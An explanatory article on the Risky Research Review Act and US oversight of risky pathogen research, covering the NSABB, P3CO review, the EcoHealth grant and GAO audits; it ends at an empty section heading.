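# The Risky Research Review Act and proposals to replace the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity model

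## How the United States reviewed risky pathogen research before the bill

In July 2024 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board within the executive branch. Federal agencies would be able to fund experiments that might make dangerous pathogens worse only if the Board voted to approve them.

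When Paul introduced the bill, the agencies that funded the research made that decision. The most important here is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research arm of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). NIH also runs the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the government's main advisory committee on the subject. Much of the dispute over the bill is about whether one agency should both fund the research and run the committee that advises on it.

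### Gain-of-function research and DURC

The term "gain of function" covers far more research than the bill does. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, applies it to any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. That includes uncontroversial work such as altering a bacterium to make human insulin. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, such as altering a bird flu virus to learn whether it could pass between mammals. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that the altered virus will escape or that somebody will steal or copy it.

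Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research meant for good ends whose results someone could misuse, with little or no change, to do serious harm. The worry is often about information. Carrie Wolinetz, who once headed the NIH office that runs the NSABB, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in written testimony that much of the early debate was about whether scientists should publish their full methods when they had, for example, made a mousepox virus more virulent (Wolinetz, 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). Mousepox infects mice, but a reader might try the same technique on a pathogen that infects people.

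A single experiment can fall into both categories, as the bird flu example does. But the government wrote separate rules for each category and did not try to merge them until 2024.

### The NSABB

The NSABB grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001, which made officials nervous about what a terrorist might learn from scientific journals. In 2004 the National Academies, the private institution that advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report listed kinds of pathogen experiment that deserved extra scrutiny and called for a federal advisory group to help the funding agencies with oversight. The government set up the NSABB the following year.

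The charter on NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* allows the board up to 25 voting members. They are outside experts in fields from virology to law enforcement, and they serve as individuals for terms of up to four years. The Secretary of HHS appoints them and picks the chair. At least eight federal departments and offices, including Defense, Agriculture and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also send nonvoting representatives.

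NIH administers the board on a small budget of about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one staff member's time. Under the charter, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves every agenda, and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. Federal law requires every advisory committee to have an official in this role, but the arrangement is awkward here because NIH funds much of the research the board discusses. Since the board cannot call its own meetings, it depends on NIH's willingness to consult it.

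That interest has come and gone. Under its charter, the committee is expected to meet about three times a year, but NIH's list shows no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014, and only five from June 2017 to the end of 2024. In July 2014, Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that an NIH official had emailed nearly half the members to say their service was ending. NIH called the change routine rotation and pointed out that it had renewed the departing members' terms several times. That may well be true, but the committee still lost much of its experience a few months before the government took up its largest question yet, the funding of gain-of-function research.

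### What "advisory" meant in practice

The NSABB became briefly famous for reviewing two NIH-funded studies of how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. The virus rarely passed from person to person, but the Congressional Research Service notes an estimate that it killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it from birds. Teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin sought to publish the studies in 2011, and the government asked the NSABB whether the papers should appear in full. That December, the committee recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reviewing revised manuscripts, it reversed its recommendation, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam paper. *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June.

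Neither recommendation was binding, so the journals could have published both papers in January. The viruses already existed by the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, so it could advise only on who should read about them. NIH had decided to fund the experiments long before, without the board's involvement.

The NSABB's advice had more influence on general policy, though it took effect slowly. According to Wolinetz, the federal DURC policies, the first of which came out in 2012, were based mainly on a framework the NSABB proposed in 2007. In 2016 the committee proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the NSABB thought the risks of this work significant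 enough to warrant additional federal oversight. The White House issued guidance along those lines in January 2017 and recommended that departments develop their own review procedures, but only HHS did so.

The government adopted only some of the NSABB's 2023 recommendations. Its 2024 policy accepted the committee's call for extra review of work on any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, even one that was fairly harmless to begin with. The committee also recommended "Enhanced Oversight of nonfederally funded and international research", as quoted in *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion piece in Infection Control Today. The 2024 policy did not cover privately funded research because it bound only research with federal funding, and the NSABB, as an advisory committee, could only repeat its recommendation.

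### How a proposal moved through review

From 2012, ordinary grant applications were subject to a set of policies that agencies enforced as conditions of funding. These applications never went through the NSABB.

The 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) required each funding agency to review its current projects and new proposals for such research. A companion policy in 2014 extended oversight to universities. A scientist working with a listed pathogen had to notify an institutional review entity, a local committee that at most institutions was the existing biosafety committee. If the committee judged the work to be DURC, it notified the funding agency and drafted a plan to reduce the risk, which the agency approved or sent back. Neither policy required approval from anyone outside the institution and the agency.

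Both policies applied only to seven types of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins. Wolinetz traces this compromise to years of failure to agree on a definition that would cover the dangerous studies without also covering a great many safe ones. Researchers working on any other pathogen could ignore the rules, and Wolinetz concedes that this invited "checkbox compliance". The policies were never meant to stop experiments, but on Wolinetz's account they were valuable because they made scientists and officials stop to consider misuse, which few had done before.

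In October 2014 the White House took a blunter step. After the H5N1 dispute and a run of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, it paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Somebody had to work out which grants this meant, and that fell to the funder. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it believed the pause covered. (It left out one grant that paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a choice that later became the best-known grievance against the whole system.)

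The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS published the procedure known as P3CO review, after the White House guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It applied to proposals to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen: one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make them seriously ill, which somebody had made more transmissible or more virulent. Making a vaccine or tracking a natural outbreak did not count as enhancement. A proposal went through these steps:

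1. A scientist applied to a funding agency, in practice usually NIH, and other scientists scored the application for merit.
2. If the agency was thinking of funding it, the agency's staff judged whether the work could reasonably be expected to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If they thought not, the application went ahead like any other.
3. If they thought so, they referred it to a panel at HHS. The panel asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could handle the work and whether the likely benefits justified the risk.
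4. The panel sent a recommendation back to the agency, which decided whether to fund the work, fund it with conditions or turn it down.

The second step mattered most, because the panel reviewed only what the agency sent it, and in the following years the agency sent only a handful of projects. This arrangement had a practical reason, since NIH receives tens of thousands of applications a year and its own staff read them. But the test staff had to apply was loose. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that staff would identify these proposals consistently, and that it tell the public more about who sat on the panel and how they used the criteria. GAO found that HHS had done neither by December 2025. HHS also did not publish the panel's assessments or say how many proposals were withdrawn after agencies referred them. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether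 the panel saw so few projects because few were dangerous or because staff rarely referred them.

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace all of this, to take effect a year later. It sorted research into two categories. Category 1 was DURC, with a much longer list of pathogens that now covered every "select agent" (the nearly 70 pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold). The institution and the funding agency would share the review. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which the agency's parent department would also review. The severity threshold was lower than in 2017, since a pathogen that caused "moderate to severe disease" could now qualify, and it no longer mattered how dangerous the starting material was.

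The policy covered more research but left the same people in charge. Scientists and their institutions would flag a proposal, and the funding agency would still decide whether to refer it to the department. Wolinetz, testifying two months after the policy came out, called the American framework as a whole arguably "the most rigorous system of oversight of pathogen research in the world". Even if that is true, it does not answer the objection about who decides.

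In May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was to take effect, an executive order directed the White House science office to write a replacement and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July 2026 and replaced the 2024 policy, along with the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

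### The NSABB in late 2026

The NSABB still exists. On 1 September 2026, NIH described it as a federal advisory committee and listed five voting members, leaving 20 seats empty. The most recent meeting NIH listed was on 21 November 2024. The committee's last assignment was to advise on the risks of computer models, including AI tools, that could help design a dangerous pathogen. NIH designed that task to fit the 2024 policy, which no longer exists.

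The board's charter dates from 7 April 2024 and lapses after two years unless the government renews it, and NIH's page showed no renewal. A statute requires the board to exist, so a lapsed charter would not end it, but a federal advisory committee cannot legally meet without a current charter. It is unclear whether the government renewed the charter or filled the empty seats in the autumn of 2026.

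Some of the confusion about the NSABB's fate comes from its name, which resembles that of the National Science Board, an unrelated body that oversees the National Science Foundation. The Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board on 24 April 2026, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

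## What the bill would do, and what has happened to it in Congress

The Risky Research Review Act would leave the NSABB in place, and neither the 2024 text nor the 2025 text names it. The bill would add a Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose vote would bind the agency funding the research.

The current version is S. 854, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). It would cover only federally funded research, including work in government laboratories. A company spending its own money would not need the Board's approval.

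### Who would sit on the Board

The President would appoint the Board's nine members, all US citizens, for four-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. Five would be life scientists, two national security experts and one a biosafety expert, all from outside government. The ninth, the executive director, would be a distinguished life scientist who chairs the Board and works for it full time. Only the executive director would need Senate confirmation to take office. For the other seats, the President would have to consider people recommended by the senior Republican and Democrat on two congressional committees, but could choose others.

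Much of the text is about keeping the funding agencies at a distance. Nobody who has been a federal employee in the previous three years could join, and the executive director must also have stayed out of federally funded high-risk research for that long. No more than four members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security or Energy, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or NIH's infectious disease institute. (People who once worked for other parts of NIH would not count toward the four.)

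The Board would also write conflict-of-interest criteria, in consultation with the Office of Government Ethics, and review every member against them. Members would have to disclose any high-risk research they had done, which the bill treats as a potential conflict that could lead to recusal or removal. They could keep outside jobs if the ethics office agreed.

The President could remove a member only for cause, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and would have to send Congress the reasons within ten days. The Board could hire up to 25 staff, none of whom could take part in federally funded research. The bill authorizes $30 million a year through fiscal year 2035, about 200 times the NSABB's budget, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill.

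### One proposal, from application to decision

Suppose a university virologist applies for an NIH grant to study how a bird influenza virus might come to infect a new host species. This hypothetical study resembles the H5N1 experiments that the NSABB reviewed in 2011.

Two definitions determine whether the project needs the Board's approval. A high-consequence pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, or one on a list. The list includes influenza A viruses other than ordinary seasonal strains, the groups of coronaviruses that contain SARS and MERS, smallpox, Ebola and plague. High-risk life sciences research is either gain-of-function research, meaning an experiment that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, or DURC involving such a pathogen. The DURC definition lists 13 kinds of result, including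 a change in host range, so the virologist's project qualifies even if nobody expects the altered virus to be deadlier.

The university first attests, under penalty of perjury, whether the project is high-risk research and whether the university is doing active research with any select agent or toxin. If either answer is yes, it must also disclose the funding sources for all of its active research.

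NIH would then have to certify that the attestation is valid, using a process it designed in consultation with the Board, and send the proposal to the Board. It would have to check "no" answers the same way as "yes" answers, and keep records that the Board could audit. Agency staff would still screen proposals first, as they did under P3CO review, but the Board could overrule them.

At least 30 days before it plans to make the award, NIH must notify the Board and enclose the attestation and the certification. The Board has 120 days from receiving the notice to review the project and decide by majority vote. NIH cannot pay in the meantime, so the virologist might wait four months. The bill does not provide for approval by default, so the ban on funding would stay in force if the Board missed its deadline.

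The Board would have to consider eleven factors. Several concern possible harm to public health and safety, national security, and large populations of animals and plants. The Board would consider the risks of the physical material and of the information separately, which matters when published results might be as useful to an attacker as the virus itself. It would also ask how likely the work is to benefit public health, whether any of it would take place abroad, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether a safer method could deliver the same benefits. The Board could not treat any single factor as decisive. Taken literally, this would allow it to approve a project whose risks it believed outweighed the benefits, though a majority seems unlikely to do so.

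The Board would also vote on minimum safety conditions covering the laboratory's containment level, engineering and operating controls, security measures and checks on the people doing the work. The executive director would tell NIH the outcome within five days. If the Board refused the grant, its two oversight committees in Congress would be told at the same time. NIH would have ten days to ask for a meeting about the decision, and the bill provides no further appeal.

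If the Board approved the grant, the university would have to disclose every subcontract and get NIH's consent before making one. If a project began as ordinary research and became risky, the scientists would have to pause within 24 hours of noticing the change and notify the agency in writing within five days. They could resume if the agency decided the work was not high-risk. Otherwise the agency would send the project to the Board.

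In an emergency, such as bird flu beginning to spread among people, NIH could request expedited review and explain to Congress why it was needed. If 15 days passed without a decision, NIH could fund the work temporarily. The bill sets no limit on how long this temporary funding may last.

### What the Board could call in

The duty to notify the Board would cover far more than high-risk research. Agencies would have to give 30 days' notice of every planned award for life sciences research, which the bill defines as the study or use of any living organism, any virus, or anything they produce. With 25 staff, the Board could look closely at only a few of the notices.

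The Board could choose any proposal for review. Once it told an agency that it was reviewing a proposal, the agency could not make the award until the Board had ruled. The Board would have the final say on whether a disputed project counts as high-risk and on what the bill's definitions mean. It could add, by majority vote, pathogens to the list and new categories of research to the definition of DURC. It could also examine classified research and suspend funding for projects already under way when the bill became law.

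These powers address the main weakness of P3CO review, the panel's reliance on agency referrals. They also make it hard to predict how much research the Board would control. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University chemist who supports the bill, estimated less than 0.1 percent of biomedical research in a statement published with the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act to Oversee Gain-of-Function Research Advances*. NIH receives tens of thousands of applications each year, so that would be tens of proposals. Ebright gave no calculation, and the Board could widen the definitions after the bill passed.

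### How the text changed

The first draft was much broader. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), which Paul introduced as S. 4667, defined high-risk research to include anything that "could pose a threat to public health, safety, or national security". The definition also covered collecting or monitoring potential pandemic pathogens, so a team swabbing wild birds for influenza would have needed the Board's approval. The draft's list of life sciences included stem cell research, marine biology and health robotics.

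Paul then negotiated the September 2024 substitute version of the *Risky Research Review Act* with Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate committee at the time. S. 854 repeats that substitute almost word for word, apart from the fiscal years and the House committee that would oversee the Board.

| | July 2024 text | September 2024 substitute and S. 854 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research with dual-use potential or that could threaten health, safety or security; all research on potential pandemic pathogens, including surveillance | Gain-of-function research, and DURC involving a high-consequence pathogen |
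| Veto over research that is not high-risk | Yes, by majority vote | No separate veto, but the Board can call in a proposal and hold up the award while it decides |
| Senate confirmation | All members | Executive director only |
| Penalties for applicants | Possible permanent ban on federal funding, with no need to prove intent | Proceedings to suspend or bar them from federal funding, if they knowingly broke the rules |
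| Penalties for agency staff | Removal, demotion, suspension or a bar on federal employment; a fine of at least $10,000; loss of federal pension and security clearance | Ordinary civil service discipline and permanent loss of security clearance, if they knowingly broke the rules |
| Funding source | $30 million a year from Homeland Security grants | $30 million a year, with no transfer from another department |
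| Start of funding ban | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| Start of Board review | 180 days after enactment | 270 days after enactment |

The largest concession was dropping the Board's veto over ordinary research. The July text would have let the Board block a federal grant for any biology project, including one it agreed was not high-risk. The penalties also changed a good deal. Under the earlier version, a program officer who certified an application wrongly but in good faith could have lost a pension, so officers would have had a strong reason to refer every application to the Board.

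### The 90-day gap

S. 854 appears to contain a drafting mistake, shown in the last two rows of the table. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, agencies could not fund high-risk research without the Board's approval, but the section that allows the Board to give approval would not take effect until 270 days after the bill became law. For the 90 days in between, nobody could approve the research. The emergency route is in the same section, so it would also be unavailable, even in a pandemic.

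Some projects would wait longer. If an agency notified the Board on day 270, the Board would have until day 390 to vote. The July 2024 text had no such gap, because the ban and the review began on the same day. The substitute gave the Board three more months to prepare but did not delay the ban to match. The text does not describe the gap as a short moratorium, though someone might defend it as one. A one-line amendment would close it.

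The reporting rules contain a smaller mistake. The Board's first annual report is due 360 days after it sets up a panel of outside scientific advisers, but the panel is optional. If the Board never set one up, it would not have to send Congress the report, although it would still have to brief the oversight committees every quarter.

### Two committee votes and no floor vote

Paul introduced S. 4667 on 10 July 2024. The next day, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held the hearing at which Wolinetz testified, which it published as *Risky Research* (2024). The committee postponed a vote on the bill on 18 September, then approved the substitute 8 to 1 on 25 September, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges bulletin *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*.

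Peters formally sent the bill to the full Senate on 5 December 2024, which placed it on the Senate calendar, the list of bills that senators may take up on the floor. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Risky Research Review Act*, lists this as the last action. The bill expired when the Congress ended four weeks later without a floor vote on it.

After Republicans won the Senate, Paul became chair of the committee. He reintroduced the bill as S. 854 on 5 March 2025, with Peters as cosponsor (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul Reintroduces Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). On the same day Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 1864 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). It went to the House committees on science and on energy and commerce.

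The Senate committee approved S. 854 on 30 July 2025. Some reports give the vote as 12 to 3, but the official tally was 11 to 2. The committee's chief clerk, Kilbride (2025), in *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*, listed all eight Republicans in favor, along with the Democrats Peters, Maggie Hassan and John Fetterman. Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, both Democrats, voted against. Two absent Democrats left instructions by proxy, Richard Blumenthal for the bill and Andy Kim against it, and adding them produces the higher figures. (AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* names Kim in place of Slotkin as the second vote against.)

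Members had filed ten amendments, including a complete substitute by Paul, but offered none at the meeting. The committee therefore approved the text as Paul had introduced it, including the 90-day gap.

S. 854 has been on the Senate calendar since 17 September 2025. The bill tracker Congress Docket showed no further action as of June 2026, and there is no sign of a floor vote since then. The Senate often passes uncontroversial bills quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this, and the bill had three known opponents on one committee. It would probably have needed floor time, which is scarce.

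Sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year. The House Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal year 2026 included a prohibition on gain-of-function research, according to the newsletter *National Defense Authorization Act Updates*. That prohibition was separate from Paul's bill, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have since tried to add his bill to a defense act.

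In a more partisan fight before the Senate committee on 29 July 2026, Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious disease institute, declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about the COVID-19 pandemic (AP, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026). A vote to hold him in contempt of Congress followed (CBS News, *What Fauci has said about COVID origins and gain-of-function research*, 2026). The episode drew attention to the bill's subject but probably did not help Paul win over Democrats.

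### What happens in January 2027

S. 854 and H.R. 1864 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes one of them in the few weeks left. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill and start again in committee. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, so Paul, who remains in the Senate, will lose his committee chair, and Griffith would be sponsoring any new bill as a member of the minority party. Peters did not run for re-election and is leaving the Senate.

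A Democratic majority would not necessarily stop the bill, since the committee approved it 8 to 1 when Peters was chair. Losing Peters may matter more, because Paul would need a new Democratic partner on the committee or elsewhere in the Senate. Counting proxies, the committee's other six Democrats split three to three on the bill in 2025.

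## The case for taking the decision away from funding agencies

Rand Paul's office interviewed dozens of scientists while drafting the bill. In July 2024, Paul told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the scientists most often recommended that neither those who fund an experiment nor those who receive the funding should judge whether it is too dangerous.

Supporters of the bill tend to make three claims without separating them: an agency that funds research has an interest in approving it, the same agency decides which proposals get further review, and an advisory board run by the agency cannot correct either problem. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

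### The argument

The argument about conflicts of interest applies even to honest officials. A program officer who has spent years building up a field, knows most of the scientists in it, and has glowing peer reviews of a proposal is badly placed to decide that the experiment should not happen at all. Gerald Parker, a Texas A&M veterinarian who had chaired the NSABB, told the committee that keeping oversight separate from program funding is a widely recognized best practice. Paul conceded that nobody knows the officials' motives, but he weakened the argument by hinting, without giving details, that some scientists had changed their opinions and then received multimillion-dollar awards.

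Even an unbiased agency could refer too few projects for review. Paul said members of the P3CO panel had complained that they could review only what the agencies sent them. Robert Redfield, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2018 to 2021, thought the 2024 policy had the same flaw, because it still relied on people volunteering their own work for scrutiny.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified alongside Parker that the NSABB's chair reports to the department whose research the board oversees, and that the department "can dismiss him or ignore him as they please". HHS also controls what the board works on. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), HHS asked the board in January 2020 to evaluate the policies and to advise on how much to tell the public about research on enhanced pathogens, then revised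 the assignment in 2022 to concentrate on the evaluation. Paul said that Anthony Fauci had fired a number of members for disagreeing about gain-of-function research, but he offered no evidence of the motive. He was apparently referring to the 2014 departures, which NIH called routine rotation.

Redfield also wants outsiders involved because NIH's reviewers ask whether a study is good science and might help patients but, in his view, hardly consider national security. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue for moving final approval from NIH to an independent commission that includes security experts. They want Congress to do this by statute because a new president can reverse an executive order. Gary Peters, the bill's Democratic sponsor, was more guarded at the 2024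 hearing and warned against "reactionary limits" on federal research. His main concern was transparency, since neither Congress nor the public can tell whether anyone did the checks unless agencies explain their decisions.

Many supporters also believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Neither a laboratory origin nor a natural one has been proven, but the conflict-of-interest argument does not depend on the answer. Paul made a similar point at the hearing, where he called the mere possibility of a laboratory origin reason enough to act. A laboratory origin would not show that NIH's reviews were biased, because a Chinese laboratory can run experiments without American money, and neither NIH nor the proposed Board would have authority over those. Paul also quoted Redfield's view that the bill might have prevented the pandemic, which holds only if the virus came from an experiment that a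 US agency paid for.

### The Senate hearings

The Senate committee and its subcommittees have held at least four hearings on the subject. A subcommittee held the first, "Revisiting Gain of Function Research", in 2022, two years before there was a bill. The second, in June 2024, was about the origins of COVID-19. Its witnesses included Robert Garry, who co-wrote a much-disputed 2020 paper arguing that the virus was not engineered. Peters said afterwards that the witnesses had raised the need for stronger oversight of risky research, and the committee called another hearing on that question for 11 July.

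The July 2024 hearing is the most useful of the four. Only one of its four witnesses, Redfield, explicitly endorsed Paul's bill. He also wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function research until the country had debated its value. Parker supported the White House's new policy and asked Congress to fund it and give it legal force. But he also wanted a new independent authority to combine scattered biosafety functions and fund research on laboratory safety. Carrie Wolinetz, the former NIH official, preferred to improve the existing system.

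Esvelt wanted an independent board with a wider remit than Paul's. It would decide which laboratories could have which pathogens and genetic sequences, cover privately funded work, and include members of the public. To show why, he described a test in which his team, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies under a false name, and 36 shipped them. The orders broke no law and needed no federal grant, so Paul's Board would have had no power over them.

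The witnesses disagreed most about what an independent body should review. Redfield wanted it to ask about national security, Esvelt was most worried about pathogens that spread easily, and Wolinetz warned that "high risk" was too vague for a statute. They were closer on independence than the senators' questioning suggested, and even Wolinetz was open to discussing whether to "introduce independence earlier in the process". Wolinetz also confirmed to Senator Roger Marshall that the funding institute decided whether a project went to the P3CO panel, and that its staff probably made the decision in the EcoHealth case. No witness presented evidence on how often staff got such decisions wrong.

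The hearing of 29 July 2026 added almost nothing about oversight. Paul had subpoenaed Fauci, who declined to answer more than 100 times, according to the AP. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) reported that he invoked the Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination and told the committee that Paul's only purpose was to obtain something that would support a prosecution. Fauci ran the institute that funded most of the disputed research, so he might have explained how its staff decided what to refer, but his refusals are not evidence either way.

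### Four projects

The P3CO panel reviewed four projects from the end of 2017 to the end of 2024, all of them from NIH's infectious disease institute. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office that coordinated the panel, gives the outcomes in its *Research Reviews*.

| Year referred | Research | Panel's view | What the institute did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
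| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019, with the changes as conditions |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centers | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest of the project |
| 2024 | Not published | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The institute had first funded the two 2018 projects in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped their gain-of-function experiments. So in about seven years the institute referred only two proposals that the pause had not already covered.

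The panel objected to half of the proposals it reviewed, and the institute never paid for work that the panel had rejected, so the panel does not seem to have approved proposals automatically. Accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported that the panel had found it acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. If GAO is right, the funding agency was more cautious than the panel. On either account, any failure of the system happened before the panel's review, among the proposals that never reached it.

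Nobody knows how many projects should have gone to the panel. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year on the pathogens and toxins covered by the DURC policies. Four is a small number by comparison, but most of these projects may have had no reason to go to the panel because they worked with dangerous pathogens without enhancing them.

### The EcoHealth grant

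The best-documented decision not to seek further review concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that received nearly $8 million from NIH between 2014 and 2021, according to The Intercept (2023). EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016, NIH staff had to decide whether the 2014 funding pause covered this work. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know sued for their emails, which became public in 2025. Its account, *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, is hostile to NIH but quotes the emails at length.

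In a progress report submitted a month late, in May 2016, EcoHealth disclosed that the Wuhan laboratory had already built two hybrid viruses by inserting spike genes, which help a virus enter cells, from newly found relatives of SARS into another bat virus, WIV1. EcoHealth now wanted to test the hybrids on human cells and on mice with human genes, and to make similar hybrids from MERS. The program officer, Erik Stemmy, and a grants specialist asked whether the pause applied.

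Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, replied that the viruses were "SARS-like", not SARS, that WIV1 had never been shown to infect people, and that earlier work suggested the hybrids would be no more harmful. He promised to stop the work if they proved more harmful. In his letter, he cited a recent paper on WIV1 but did not mention its conclusion that viruses in this group could infect people directly.

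On 30 June Stemmy forwarded the assurances to more than a dozen colleagues, several of whom managed the institute's research programs. Linda Lambert, who headed the respiratory diseases branch, judged that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". Lambert thought the MERS work was more likely to qualify as gain-of-function research but found Daszak's safeguards sufficient. Others replied in a line or two that they agreed. The institute cleared the experiments on 7 July, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was built on.

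One official, Irene Glowinski, kept asking questions after the letter had gone out, including whether anybody had approved the Wuhan laboratory's containment. This led a colleague to wonder whether a SARS gene made the hybrids select agents, which would have required permission from the program that CDC helps to run. The colleague decided that a single gene "should be OK", and nobody checked with CDC.

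One of the hybrids later proved far more infectious than WIV1 in the mice, and the department's inspector general found that EcoHealth had not told NIH immediately, as The Intercept reported. The same audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards* (2023), found that NIH had identified possible risks in the research but did not monitor it effectively, and had used its discretion not to refer it to HHS. Wolinetz told the Senate committee that NIH had no evidence at the time that the work fell within the P3CO definition. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

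NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant "for convenience" in April 2020, then reinstated and immediately suspended it that July, according to the group's letter of protest, *Response to the Reinstatement and immediate suspension of 2R01Al110964* (2021). Funding later resumed, but HHS suspended the grant in 2024 and barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal money in 2025.

The emails are good evidence that the institute ruled on its own grant, quickly and informally, and took much of its information from the grantee. They also contradict Paul's statement at the 2024 hearing that there was not a scrap of paper showing that officials had discussed whether the work was gain-of-function research. They are much weaker evidence of bias. Stemmy raised the question without outside prompting, and none of the emails that U.S. Right to Know quotes mentions protecting the grant.

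Critics of the decision disagree about what went wrong. Richard Ebright of Rutgers called Lambert's interpretation of the pause a "deliberate misrepresentation". Steven Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, thought the officials lacked the scientific background to test Daszak's claims. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist and co-founder of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of this research, blamed the lack of independent oversight and public transparency.

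### What GAO examined

GAO has five tests for oversight of activities such as nuclear power, in which accidents are rare but could do great harm. The overseer should be able to carry out reviews, be open about them, have the right expertise, be independent of those it oversees and have the power to enforce its rules. In 2023 GAO applied these tests to P3CO review. Its auditors read the policies and the files of two funded projects, and interviewed officials and ten outside experts or groups.

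They found shortcomings in transparency and in the ability to carry out reviews. The rule required agencies to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but did not define the phrase. One expert said some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain." NIH officials insisted the criteria were clear, although the infectious disease institute had written its own guidance for staff to refer a proposal when in doubt.

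GAO did not list a lack of independence among the shortcomings. It noted that a program officer and then an internal committee at the institute screened each proposal before referral, and it reported that the agencies described such committees as independent. That description seems generous, because GAO's own definition requires an overseer to be "structurally distinct and separate" from those it oversees, and the committee sits inside the institute that awards the grant. The HHS panel came closer to meeting the definition, but it relied on that committee to refer proposals to it.

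The July 2026 policy has superseded GAO's two unfulfilled recommendations on P3CO review. CDC sought new legal authority in response to a third recommendation, on exemptions from the select agent rules during emergencies, and GAO considers that recommendation implemented.

The January 2026 report is less useful on this question. GAO reviewed 11 articles and seven policy documents, interviewed eight experts and compared HHS's written procedures with federal biosafety guidance. The procedures were broadly consistent with the guidance, but GAO did not check whether staff followed them, and it applied only one of its five tests, openness. It found that HHS agencies already reported the risks of DURC projects, and the steps taken to reduce them, to a White House adviser but did not publish this information. GAO recommended that the agencies publish it where appropriate. HHS neither agreed nor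 disagreed. ASPR has since promised to post information on reviews under the July 2026 policy but has not yet posted any.

### Bias or narrow definitions?

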